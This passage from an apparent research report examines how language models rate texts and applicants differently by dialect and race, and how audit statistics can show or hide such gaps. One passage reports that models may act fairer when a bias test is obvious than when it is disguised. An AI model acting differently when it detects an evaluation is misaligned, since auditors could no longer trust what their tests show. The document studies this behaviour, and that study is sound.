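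The text and the caption may not conflict on side-by-side rating with labels. According to the text, AAVE tweets received low scores on favourable traits less often with labels than without them. According to the caption, AAVE tweets received such scores more often than SAE tweets did. Both could be true if labels reduced the number of very low scores for AAVE tweets but still left them rated well below SAE tweets.

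The effect sizes are clearer, but they don't support a general rule either. In side-by-side rating, labels increased the differences for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. In single rating, they reduced them for DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.1-8B. This conflicts with the claim in the discussion section that labels intensify the bias "across all models and traits". The results better support a narrower claim, that labels can increase the bias when both texts are in the prompt. Similarly, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, 2025) found that naming people as dialect speakers amplified bias more than the dialect itself did.

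The labelled side-by-side prompt always puts the SAE tweet first and the AAVE tweet second, so a model that favoured whichever text came first would appear to favour SAE. The paper doesn't describe swapping the order in the unlabelled condition either. Running every pair in both orders would distinguish a preference for the first text from a preference for SAE.

### Dialect in newer models

The models in the dialect study date from 2024, and several generations have appeared since. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether newer models behave the same way. Törnberg tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on 35 short texts in SAE and AAVE versions. The models answered yes or no to questions such as whether the writer seemed hireable.

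All 19 models rated the AAVE versions hireable less often, by 30.5 percentage points on average. Sixteen rated the writers intelligent less often, and the average gap across all the models was 17.9 points. All 19 rated the AAVE messages as angrier, by an average of 15.3 points. The widest gap, 77.4 points, was for professional tone. The hireability and intelligence results are more telling, because tone and articulation are partly about wording.

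Törnberg made the AAVE versions by adding documented features of the dialect, such as habitual "be" and the dropped "is", while keeping the content the same, so careless typing is less likely to explain the ratings than it is with real tweets. However, the set of constructed texts is small, and they may contain more dialect features than people normally use.

The same models also rated biographies that differed only in the name. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average. So models that favoured Black applicants when a name indicated race penalised applicants who wrote in AAVE. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for hiring bias that auditors can easily spot, while leaving dialect largely alone. The uniform result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since the study did not compare models before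 and after such training. The dialect and name tests also used different texts. However, DeepSeek-V3 was included in both, and the direction of its bias depended on whether dialect or a name indicated race.

Törnberg's yes-or-no answers show that the dialect gap has the same direction in newer models, but they can't show whether AAVE writers would get fewer 5s, more 1s or a different mix of middle ratings on a five-step scale.

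### Names and stated attributes

Audits that use names find much smaller gaps, and the direction depends on the model. In the yes-or-no hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, selected candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results don't survive a correction for testing fourteen models. Gao and colleagues attribute the change to developers' later training methods, but with only one model from 2023, they can't show that the whole earlier generation leaned towards White names.

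Some of their later models are closely related to those in the dialect study. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured Black names by 1.04 points and GPT-4o-mini did so by 0.61. The confusion over "GPT-4.0-mini" matters because GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini have opposite biases on names. If the dialect study in fact used GPT-3.5-turbo, its results would be weaker evidence of how newer OpenAI models treat race.

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) stated each applicant's race explicitly. Each prompt described an applicant as, for example, a young Black woman with a degree, and asked for a rating from 0 to 100 for a loan, a job interview or a flat. Within each setting, every applicant had the same finances or work record. Across 18 models, Black applicants averaged higher ratings than White applicants, by 0.94 points for credit, 1.14 for hiring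 and 1.62 for housing. White men without degrees had the lowest average of the eight combinations of race, gender and education in all three settings. In hiring they averaged 92.71, 3.66 points below Black women with degrees.

Rescaled from 0-to-100 to the length of a 1-to-5 scale, Chupilkin's race gaps are roughly 0.04 to 0.07 points, compared with 1.48 points for DeepSeek-V3's side-by-side dialect gap on articulation. The tasks and models differ, so the ratio between these gaps isn't meaningful, but the choice of task alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. A dialect changes words throughout a text, not just the few that give a name or state a race.

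Chupilkin also notes that the hiring ratings were crowded near the top, with an average of 94.68 and 14.32 percent at exactly 100. Small gaps between group averages could therefore come mainly from differences in how often each group received a perfect score. The results don't include those rates.

### Whether side-by-side rating enlarges or reverses a gap

Kondapally and colleagues found that side-by-side rating enlarged a gap already present in single rating, while Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, found that a similar change could reverse a gap. Lukk gave 14 models 600 requests for help with medical costs, rent or education, under names that signal race and gender. When models rated the requests one at a time from 1 to 5, those with Black names averaged 0.09 points higher than those with White names. The advantage over White names was 0.06 for Hispanic names and 0.05 for Asian names.

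When the same models ranked several requests in one prompt, Asian names ranked 0.067 places below White names. Hispanic names ranked 0.044 places below, with an interval that just includes zero, and Black names showed no difference. The reversal is therefore clear only for Asian names, and it is very small compared with the effect of what people wrote. When models divided $10,000 among the requests, people whose need had an outside cause, such as losing a job, received on average $469 more than people whose need came from their own choice, such as quitting.

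Lukk also found that models behave differently when a comparison is obvious. When the requests in a prompt were identical except for names signalling different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. Lukk then disguised the comparison by pairing the names with different stories, balanced so each group had each story equally often across prompts. The average race gap rose from $36 to $121. Models may detect that the obvious version is a test, or they may just treat identical requests identically, as they should.

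Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer-generation models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points in single hiring ratings, about half what Lukk found, but the study found no difference in disguised rankings.

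How much a result of "no difference" rules out depends on its precision. After adding 12,000 ranked places in hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places, which is below the 0.067 that Lukk reported for Asian names. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage. Their main test also concerned Black names, for which Lukk had found no ranking penalty. Their interval for Asian names is too wide to exclude a reversal as small as Lukk's. When they reran Lukk's requests on their models, both effects were in the same direction as in the original, but neither was clearly different from zero.

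The newer audit casts doubt on how far the reversal extends beyond aid requests, but it does not show that Lukk was wrong. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their rankings and suggest that forcing a strict order may create part of the effect.

Neither result directly contradicts the dialect study. Both audits asked for a ranking when several people were in the prompt, whereas Kondapally and colleagues asked for two separate scores from 1 to 5. Moving one person up a ranking moves another down, but a model giving separate scores can give both texts a 4. The signals differ as well. When applications in a prompt were identical except for race or a hobby, the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested tied the candidates every time. Two dialect versions of a tweet always differ on the page, so a model always has a difference on which to base different scores. This could explain why side-by-side prompts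 widened the gap for dialect but produced ties for names, although testing it would take an audit that used both signals with the same models and the same scale. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their conclusions may not transfer to dialect.

They did find that the first candidate in a prompt gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. An order effect that small would explain little of the side-by-side gaps in the dialect study, where DeepSeek-V3's d was above 0.5 on eleven traits. But the older and smaller models in that study may respond more strongly to order, and the effect may differ between prompts with two texts and prompts with four.

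Vohra and Ravikiran also describe a mistake of their own that would spoil a score-by-score comparison just as easily. In a test of different prompt wordings, their schedule happened to give Black names weaker applications. Under one new wording, Black names averaged 3.01 and White names 3.43, which looked like strong bias. The apparent effect of the wording vanished once they compared the same applications. A dominance comparison on the original data would have shown Black names receiving low scores more often because of the weaker applications rather than race.

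### What the later audits report about individual scores

Lukk, and Vohra and Ravikiran, used the same 1-to-5 range as the dialect study, but they report differences in average ratings rather than each group's share at every score. The 0.09-point advantage Lukk found for Black names could mean that nine requests in a hundred moved up by one point, which would matter little to most applicants, or that about two in a hundred went from a 1 to a 5, which would completely change the outcome for those few.

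The raw responses from both audits are public, so anyone can work out which it was. Lukk's audit includes 2,100 single ratings for each racial group across the 14 models. Counting how often each group received each score would produce a dominance pattern for names that could be compared with the one for dialect. The total number of ratings is known for every model.

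## Mean gaps, cumulative shares and cut-off scores

Auditors who publish only average ratings have still collected the level gaps, because both come from the same counts. A group's average is each score multiplied by its share, added up over the scale. Subtracting B's average from A's gives the mean gap:

mean gap = 1 × D(1) + 2 × D(2) + 3 × D(3) + 4 × D(4) + 5 × D(5)

In the shifted example, the level gaps are −5, −5, −5, +10 and +5 percentage points. Multiplying each gap by its level and adding the results gives −0.05 − 0.10 − 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.35, so A's average rating is 0.35 points higher than B's. In the equal-mean example, the gaps are −10, 0, +20, 0 and −10 percentage points, and the same calculation gives −0.10 + 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.

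Many different sets of level gaps produce the same mean gap, so the level gaps can't be recovered from it. Because the level gaps sum to zero, subtracting the same number from every score leaves the mean gap unchanged. Subtracting 3 gives weights of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. In the equal-mean example, the 20-point gap at score 3 then contributes nothing, and the contributions from the two gaps of −10 at scores 1 and 5 cancel.

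### Opposite extremes behind a zero average

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber report a case of such cancelling in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave three small models 360 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of short stories followed by questions that invite a stereotype. In one story, a boy and a girl talk to their teacher after a maths lesson, and the model rates how far it agrees that one of them is bad at maths. For half of the questions, the story doesn't contain the answer. The researchers converted each rating to a number from −1 (strongly counters the stereotype) to +1 (strongly reinforces it).

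On the unanswerable questions, Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, had a net bias score of −0.1 percent, which is not significantly different from zero. Yet 24.4 percent of its answers scored above 0.6 in the stereotype-reinforcing direction, a percentage that Merzlyakova and colleagues call the polarisation index. On a five-point scale, only the most extreme answer exceeds 0.6. A nearly equal number of extreme answers in the other direction offset these in the net score. The index was 22.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, with a net score of 2.5 percent, and 34.7 percent for Mistral-7B, with a net score of 2.8 percent.

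These figures are good evidence that a near-zero average can hide many extreme ratings, but weaker evidence of stereotyping. The models rated the statements about the boy and the girl separately. Under the scoring rule, strongly disagreeing that the girl is bad at maths counters the stereotype, while strongly disagreeing that the boy is bad at maths reinforces it. A model that gave both statements a 1, which is sensible when the story doesn't settle the matter, would get one extreme score in each direction. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a counter-stereotypical answer from one that rejects the premise. A table of raw scores for each statement would help, because a model that rejected both would give only 1s, while a model that picked one of the children would also give some 5s.

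### Distances that do not cancel

The total variation distance is half the sum of the level gaps, ignoring their signs. Ignoring the signs stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling, and halving avoids double counting, since moving a rating from one score to another changes the gap at both. In the equal-mean example, the distance is (10 + 0 + 20 + 0 + 10) / 2 = 20 percent, so 200 of B's 1,000 ratings would have to change to give B the same shares as A. In the shifted example the distance is 15 percent, so by this measure the two groups with equal averages are further apart than the two with different averages.

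Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used a version of this distance in *VIBE* to test twelve models that accept speech. They played the models recordings of men and women reading the same sentences, and asked for things such as a short story or three hobbies the speaker might enjoy. They compared how often each occupation, hobby or other attribute came up for each group. Their version measures how far each group is from the average of all groups, so it also works for comparing six accents, and it rescales the result to run from 0 to 100. With two groups, it equals the ordinary total variation distance in percent.

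The highest value for gender was 45.87, for the hobbies that a model called DeSTA suggested. DeSTA often proposed baking or yoga to women and hiking or martial arts to men. Two distributions that are 46 percent apart still overlap by 54 percent, so Lin and colleagues overstate the difference when they say that a value this high means one group's distribution "barely overlaps" with the other's.

Total variation distance suits hobbies, which have no order, but it discards useful information about ratings. The distance is 10 percent whether ten texts in a hundred move from 3 to 4 or from 1 to 5.

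The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, accounts for how far the ratings move. It is the smallest total number of steps needed to turn one group's ratings into the other's, divided by the number of ratings. It is easiest to compute from the cumulative shares. Let C(k) be A's cumulative share at score k minus B's, which equals the sum of the level gaps from 1 to k. The table shows both examples in percent.

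| Score k | Equal-mean: A at or below k | Equal-mean: B | C(k) | Shifted: A at or below k | Shifted: B | C(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | −10 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 25 | 35 | −10 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| 3 | 75 | 65 | +10 | 50 | 65 | −15 |
| 4 | 95 | 85 | +10 | 85 | 90 | −5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the equal-mean example, 15 percent of B's ratings are at score 1, compared with 5 percent of A's, so 10 percent of B's ratings must cross the boundary between 1 and 2 to match A. The same reasoning applies at each boundary, so the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute cumulative gaps. This is 0.40 points for the equal-mean example and 0.35 for the shifted one.

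Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, used the Wasserstein distance to compare 23 open-weight models with human annotators who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. In a real example from the paper, four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a five-point scale. The men gave two 2s and two 3s, while the women gave two 1s, a 3 and a 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the Wasserstein distance between them is one point. Eight ratings are too few to support conclusions about men and women in general, but they show that an average may have little to do with what the raters thought.

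When the prompt contained no demographic information, ratings from models without instruction tuning were closer to White annotators' ratings than to Black annotators'. The average difference was 0.089 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Multiplied by the four steps of the rating scale, this is 0.36 points, equivalent to moving more than a third of the ratings by one step. For instruction-tuned models, the difference was about half as large, at 0.047.

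Occhipinti and colleagues contrast their Wasserstein distance with the average, which they say treats the scale as if it had equal steps. However, the Wasserstein formula also counts every step as one, so its size depends on the same assumption. Its advantage over the mean gap is instead that differences in opposite directions can't cancel out. But the distance has no direction, so a value of 0.35 points could mean that the ratings favour either group, or each group in a different part of the scale.

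### Stochastic dominance

A negative C(k) means that a smaller share of A's ratings than of B's are at or below k, so a larger share are above it. If C(k) is never positive and is negative for at least one score, A stochastically dominates B. In the shifted example, all four cumulative gaps before the final zero are negative, so A dominates. In the equal-mean example, the gaps change from negative to positive, so neither group dominates.

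The mean gap can also be written in terms of the cumulative gaps. Every rating starts at 1 and gains a point for each boundary it crosses. The share of A's ratings that cross the boundary above k, minus the share of B's, is −C(k). Adding up the boundaries gives

mean gap = −[C(1) + C(2) + C(3) + C(4)]

The mean gap is the Wasserstein sum with the signs left in, so the two measures are equal in size only when all the nonzero cumulative gaps have the same sign, as in the shifted example, where both are 0.35. A reader who has only these two numbers can therefore test for dominance. If they are equal in size and not zero, one group dominates the other. If the Wasserstein distance is larger, as in the equal-mean example, where it is 0.40 and the mean gap is 0, neither group dominates.

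The dominance pattern is sometimes enough to establish stochastic dominance, even though it records only signs. Suppose the signs of D change just once as the scores rise, from negative to positive. Then every gap up to some score m is negative or zero, and every gap above m is positive or zero.

For any k up to m, C(k) is a sum of gaps that are negative or zero, so it can't be positive. For any k above m, C(k) equals minus the sum of the gaps above k, because all five gaps sum to zero. Those gaps are all positive or zero, so again C(k) can't be positive. C(m) contains all the negative gaps and none of the positive ones, so it must be below zero. A's cumulative share is therefore never above B's and is below it at least once, which is the definition of dominance.

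This makes the percentages of cells in the dialect study more informative than they seemed. In side-by-side rating without labels, AAVE tweets led in all 12 of the low cells for favourable traits, and SAE tweets led in 16 of the 18 cells for scores 3, 4 and 5. The two exceptions can affect at most two traits, so the difference between dialects changes sign only once for at least four of the six favourable traits. The unfavourable traits had one exception in 30 cells, so the same is true of at least five of those six. If the percentages describe one table of 60 cells, the ratings favoured SAE at every possible cut-off on at least nine of the twelve traits. The argument requires equal totals for the two dialects, which side-by-side rating ensures. If the table pools three models, one of them could still differ.

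A group can also dominate when the signs of the level gaps alternate, but then dominance depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as their signs. Suppose B's shares are 20, 20, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and A's are 10, 25, 25, 25 and 15 percent. The level gaps are −10, +5, −5, +5 and +5, so B has the larger share at scores 1 and 3 and A has the larger share at the others. The cumulative gaps are −10, −5, −10 and −5, all negative, so A dominates. Level gaps of −5, +10, −15, +5 and +5 have the same signs, but their cumulative gaps are −5, +5, −10 and −5, so neither group dominates.

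### Changing the labels on the scale

Dominance matters for ordinal ratings because it determines whether a difference in averages depends on the spacing of the scores. Replace the labels 1 to 5 with any other rising numbers, and let w₁ be the step from the lowest label to the next, w₂ the following step, and so on. A rating now gains w₁ instead of one point for crossing the first boundary, so the mean gap becomes

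mean gap = −[w₁C(1) + w₂C(2) + w₃C(3) + w₄C(4)]

Because all the steps are positive, none of the terms can lower A's lead if A dominates, so A has the higher average under every possible set of labels. If one cumulative gap is negative and another positive, widening the step at the gap that favors a group will, if taken far enough, put that group ahead.

Changing one label in the equal-mean example makes the means unequal, and which group has the higher mean depends on the label changed. With labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, A averages 3.05 and B averages 3.15. With labels 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, A averages 2.95 and B averages 2.85.

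Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, apply this argument to surveys that ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Researchers use the answers to claim, for example, that married men are happier on average than single men. Bond and Lang start from the established result that, if only the order of the answers has meaning, researchers can rank two groups' averages only when one group's answers stochastically dominate the other's.

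They also argue that even dominance in the answers isn't enough. People who choose "pretty happy" aren't all equally happy, so each answer covers a range of underlying feeling. In one of their examples, 20 percent of group A are very happy, 60 percent pretty happy and 20 percent not too happy. In group B the figures are 28, 53 and 19 percent. B has more people at the top and fewer at the bottom, so B dominates in the answers. But B's answers are also more spread out. If happiness follows a bell curve in both groups, the fitted curves imply that B has more people at the very lowest levels, below about the 13th percentile. The underlying distributions cross, so some rescaling of happiness gives A the higher average.

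This stronger objection applies to a language model when the auditor treats its scores as rough readings of some finer quantity inside the model, such as how favourably it represents a group. The published scores then can't rank the groups without an assumption about how that quantity is distributed. The objection doesn't apply when the score itself determines the outcome, as when an employer interviews everyone rated 4 or higher. There is then no underlying quantity to rescale, and dominance in the scores is enough to show which group does better.

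In the journal version, Bond and Lang (2019) reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research with transformations they considered plausible. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) responded in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* by asking how much danger such reversals pose. The same question arises for an audit, because failing the dominance test can mean very little.

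For example, suppose that in the shifted case A received 41 percent 4s and 9 percent 5s, instead of 35 and 15. B, with 10 percent 5s, now receives the top score more often by one percentage point. The cumulative gaps are −5, −10, −15 and +1, so A no longer dominates. But B could have the higher average only if the step from 4 to 5 were more than 30 times as wide as each of the others. It is hard to imagine a reading of "a high level" and "strongly and completely" that would justify such a scale. An auditor can report how uneven the steps would have to be to reverse the result, which is more informative than saying only that dominance failed.

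### Selection at a cut-off

A group's selection rate at a cut-off is the share of its ratings at or above that score. The usual way to compare two groups is to divide the lower rate by the higher one. The table gives the rates in percent and, in brackets, the group with the lower rate.

| Lowest score accepted | Equal-mean: A | Equal-mean: B | Ratio | Shifted: A | Shifted: B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
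| 5 | 5 | 15 | 0.33 (A) | 15 | 10 | 0.67 (B) |
| 4 | 25 | 35 | 0.71 (A) | 50 | 35 | 0.70 (B) |
| 3 | 75 | 65 | 0.87 (B) | 80 | 70 | 0.88 (B) |
| 2 | 95 | 85 | 0.89 (B) | 95 | 90 | 0.95 (B) |

In the shifted example, B has the lower rate at every cut-off, as dominance guarantees. In the equal-mean example, an employer who accepts only 4s and 5s selects fewer of A's applicants, but one who also accepts 3s selects fewer of B's.

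US regulators have long used a rule of thumb for such ratios, called the four-fifths rule. It regards selection rates as fair if the ratio is above 0.8 (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023, *Local Law 144*). Both examples fail at cut-offs of 5 and 4 and pass at 3 and 2.

The ratios tend towards 1 as the cut-off falls because both groups' selection rates approach 100 percent. This can hide a large difference in rejection rates. At a cut-off of 2 in the equal-mean example, the ratio of 0.89 is well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but the employer rejects 15 percent of B's applicants and 5 percent of A's. For a moderation system that removes only the worst-rated posts, the threefold difference in removals matters more than the ratio. The four-fifths rule was made for hiring, where employers usually reject more applicants than they select, and it works less well when almost everyone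 passes.

The rule belongs to the law of disparate impact, under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal results, even without intent. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a US federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. The ratio is still useful to auditors, whatever its legal weight.

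### New York City's scoring rate

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to score people for hiring or promotion. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) lists the detailed rules as adopted, effective 5 July 2023.

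A comptroller's audit found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department's compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That may change, since WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

A language model that rates applicants can fall under these rules. The department's definitions cover a score if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. The employer then needs an independent audit no more than a year old.

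Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants. Each group's scoring rate is the share of its members who scored above that median, and its impact ratio is this rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The rules require these figures but set no pass mark, although Filippi and colleagues assume that people will apply the four-fifths standard anyway.

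The department illustrates the calculation with an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 92 men, 54.3 percent score above the median, and of 76 women, 44.7 percent do, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.82. These percentages correspond to 50 men and 34 women, exactly half of the 168 applicants, as expected when scores are finely graded and no one ties at the median.

On a five-point scale, many applicants will tie. In the equal-mean example, 40 percent of all ratings are 3s, and the median is 3. Only the 4s and 5s are above it, and they make up 30 percent of the ratings, not half. A's scoring rate is 25 percent and B's is 35 percent, so A has an impact ratio of 0.71.

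That result depends on the word "above". The formula given by Filippi and colleagues counts scores at or above the median. The difference hardly matters for a score from 0 to 100 with few ties. In the equal-mean example, however, counting the 3s raises the rates to 75 percent for A and 65 percent for B. The ratio becomes 0.87, which passes the four-fifths standard, and the disadvantaged group is now B. In the shifted example, the disadvantaged group stays the same, but the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.88, which also changes a fail to a pass. An auditor of a five-point rating has to follow the official wording exactly, and should also publish the shares so that readers can see how ties affected the result.

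The median can also set the cut-off unhelpfully high when a model is lenient. If the model gives just over half of all applicants a 4 or a 5, the median is likely to be 4, and only the 5s count as above it. If it gives more than half of them a 5, nobody can score above the median. Every scoring rate is then zero, and the impact ratio is zero divided by zero. The rules don't cover this case.

### Criticism of the median test

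Filippi and colleagues at Holistic AI, a company that also sent the department comments on the draft rules, object that a single cut-off at the median captures too little of the whole distribution. They construct two groups whose scores follow bell curves centred on 50, one narrow and one wide. The groups have the same average and median, so half of each group scores above 50 and the impact ratio is exactly 1, however different their spreads. But the wide group makes up most of the people selected at a high cut-off and most of those rejected at a low one.

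The equal-mean example has the same structure, but the official calculation gives it a ratio of 0.71, only because of the ties. If finer scores had split each group's 3s evenly into an upper and a lower half, 50 percent of each group would have scored above the median and the ratio would have been 1. The city's test can therefore detect or miss the same difference in spread, depending on how coarse the scale is.

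The department's first draft compared the groups' average scores. Filippi and colleagues found that this missed even more. The shifted example shows why, since B's average is 3.05 / 3.40 = 0.90 of A's, well above four-fifths, but B's selection rate at a cut-off of 4 is only 0.70 of A's. The ratio of averages also depends on how the scale is numbered. If the same five steps were numbered 0 to 4, the ratio would be 2.05 / 2.40 = 0.85.

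Filippi and colleagues also tested the median rule on a recruitment company's data, which covered 77,460 candidates with known gender or ethnicity. Ten models had scored candidates from 0 to 100, and the company passed those who reached 50. In four of the 20 combinations of model and attribute, the median and the company's actual cut-off gave different results on whether some group met the four-fifths standard. In three of these, the group fell short only at the actual cut-off. The difference was small in one of the three, with ratios of 0.80 at the median and 0.79 at the cut-off, but clear in the other two. In one of those two, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off.

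The median test agreed with the company's real decisions in 16 of the 20 combinations. That is better than the theoretical examples might suggest, but the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the test and the decisions should agree best. If an employer interviewed only the top tenth of applicants, its cut-off would be further from the median, and the test would be a less reliable guide to its decisions.

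Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements that use every cut-off: the average of a group's ratios, and the proportion of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They weight the cut-offs by the percentage of candidates rejected. A simpler version for a five-point scale gives equal weight to the four cut-offs in the table above and sets a group's ratio to 1 wherever that group has the higher rate. In the equal-mean example, A then averages 0.76 and meets the standard at two of the four cut-offs, while B averages 0.94 and meets it at all four. Both measures show A's disadvantage at the top of the scale, but B passes on both even though it is rejected three times as often as A at a cut-off of 2.

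A summary over all cut-offs will not suit an employer who uses only one. Filippi and colleagues recommend treating the score as a plain yes or no when the cut-off is known. But vendors sell the same tool to many customers. The NYCLU, New York's civil liberties union, points out that two employers may use the same 1-to-10 résumé scorer in completely different ways, and that the city's audits may obscure the consequences. If a vendor published each group's share at every score, each employer could add up the shares above its own cut-off, which would solve much of this problem.

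The city's rules rely mainly on historical data from real applicants and don't require matched pairs, so a low impact ratio may reflect differences in experience as well as the model's treatment of a group. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender, so they don't have to cover dialect. The audits would reveal a tool that marked down applicants who write in AAVE only to the extent that those applicants had stated their race and were numerous enough to lower the scoring rate of their whole group.

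## Differences within pairs and in the model's probabilities

New York's rules don't require matched pairs, and an auditor who has them loses information by counting each group's scores separately. Suppose a model gives A's text a 4 and B's a 2 in half of the pairs, and does the reverse in the other half. Each group then has 50 percent 2s and 50 percent 4s, so every D(s) is zero, as are the mean gap and the Wasserstein distance, even though the scores in every pair differ by two points. The model might favour A in texts about work and B in texts about family, so that the two biases cancel in the totals, or its scores might just be erratic.

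### The table of paired scores

To keep this information, the auditor counts pairs instead of single ratings. The table below shows one way 100 pairs could produce the shares in the shifted example. Rows give the score of A's text and columns the score of B's.

| A's score | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 4 | B: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
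| 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 3 | 35 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 10 | 100 |

The level gaps depend only on the totals. For example, D(4) is 35 − 25 = +10 points. The cells show how scores differed within pairs. Both texts received the same score in the 52 pairs on the diagonal, A's text scored higher in 37 pairs, and B's scored higher in 11. When A's text received a 3, B's received a lower score nine times and a higher score four times. Adding a sixth row and column for refusals would show how often the model rated one version of a text and refused to rate the other.

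### Direction and size

The paired Cohen's d, the dialect study's main measure, divides the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. In the table, A is two points ahead in 9 pairs and one point ahead in 28, and B is one point ahead in 11. The average difference is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.79, so d is 0.44. The sign of d shows which group the model rates higher on average, but opposite differences cancel, so d is zero for the model that alternates between 4 and 2.

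The counterfactual gap is the average size of the difference within each pair, ignoring its sign, here (9 × 2 + 28 + 11) / 100 = 0.57 points. Positive and negative differences don't cancel, so the alternating model has a gap of 2. But the gap would be the same if A and B were swapped, so it can't show which group is worse off.

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) introduced the gap for programs that detect toxic comments. One such program gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent chance. They warned that some pairs should not receive equal predictions. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight". They therefore concentrated on comments that human raters had judged harmless.

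The two measures can move in opposite directions while every share stays the same. The next table has the same shares as the shifted example but pairs the scores differently.

| Pairing of the scores | Mean gap | Counterfactual gap | Paired d |
|---|---|---|---|
| As close as possible | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| As in the table above | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| At random | 0.35 | 1.24 | 0.23 |

The first row shows the smallest counterfactual gap that these shares allow, which equals the Wasserstein distance. Someone who has only the shares can calculate this minimum but not the actual gap.

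By the usual conventions, the paired d rises from a small effect to a nearly large one, although each group's scores are the same in all three rows. The ordinary Cohen's d, which divides by the spread of the ratings instead of the spread of the differences, is 0.32 in every row. Cohen's conventions were meant for the ordinary version, so calling a paired d "large" can be misleading.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, encountered this when they had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires in the role of real employees. Changing the employee's gender gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a paired d of 0.40, the largest of any model, but shifted its answers by only a tenth of the standard deviation among the human respondents. A model that shifts nearly every answer by the same tiny amount gets a high d because the differences hardly vary. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend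 that bias audits also report the size of the shift.

In the dialect study, LLaMA-3.1-8B had the weakest d values in single rating but the largest counterfactual gaps, up to 0.27 for incoherence. Kondapally and colleagues conclude that the model is especially sensitive to dialect. But it was also the model least likely to repeat its own scores, and random variation also produces large gaps with a small d.

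The 0.27 is probably not in points on the 1-to-5 scale. For the other two models, most gaps were between 0.08 and 0.17. Scores are whole numbers, so a gap of 0.17 points would mean that at most 17 pairs in a hundred differed. Even if all 17 differed by one point in the same direction, d would be 0.45, but on articulation d was about 0.59 or higher for every model. The paper's caption calls the gaps "normalized", although the paper's formula divides only by the number of pairs. The 0.27 stands for 1.08 points if the researchers also divided by 4, the range of the scale.

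### Rating the same text twice

The programs that Garg and colleagues tested always give the same comment the same score, so any gap must come from the changed words. A language model can produce a gap even when the text is unchanged, because its ratings can vary. Suppose it gives every text in both groups a 3 with a probability of 60 percent, and a 2 or a 4 with 20 percent each. Two ratings of the same text then differ by one point 48 percent of the time and by two points 8 percent of the time, which produces a counterfactual gap of 0.64 without any bias.

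An auditor therefore needs to rate each text twice under the same conditions and use the gap between the two ratings as a baseline. Subtracting this baseline doesn't isolate the bias, though. If this model rated all of A's texts exactly one point higher, the counterfactual gap would be 1.08, and subtracting the baseline of 0.64 would leave only 0.44. The mean gap would be close to 1, because random differences average out.

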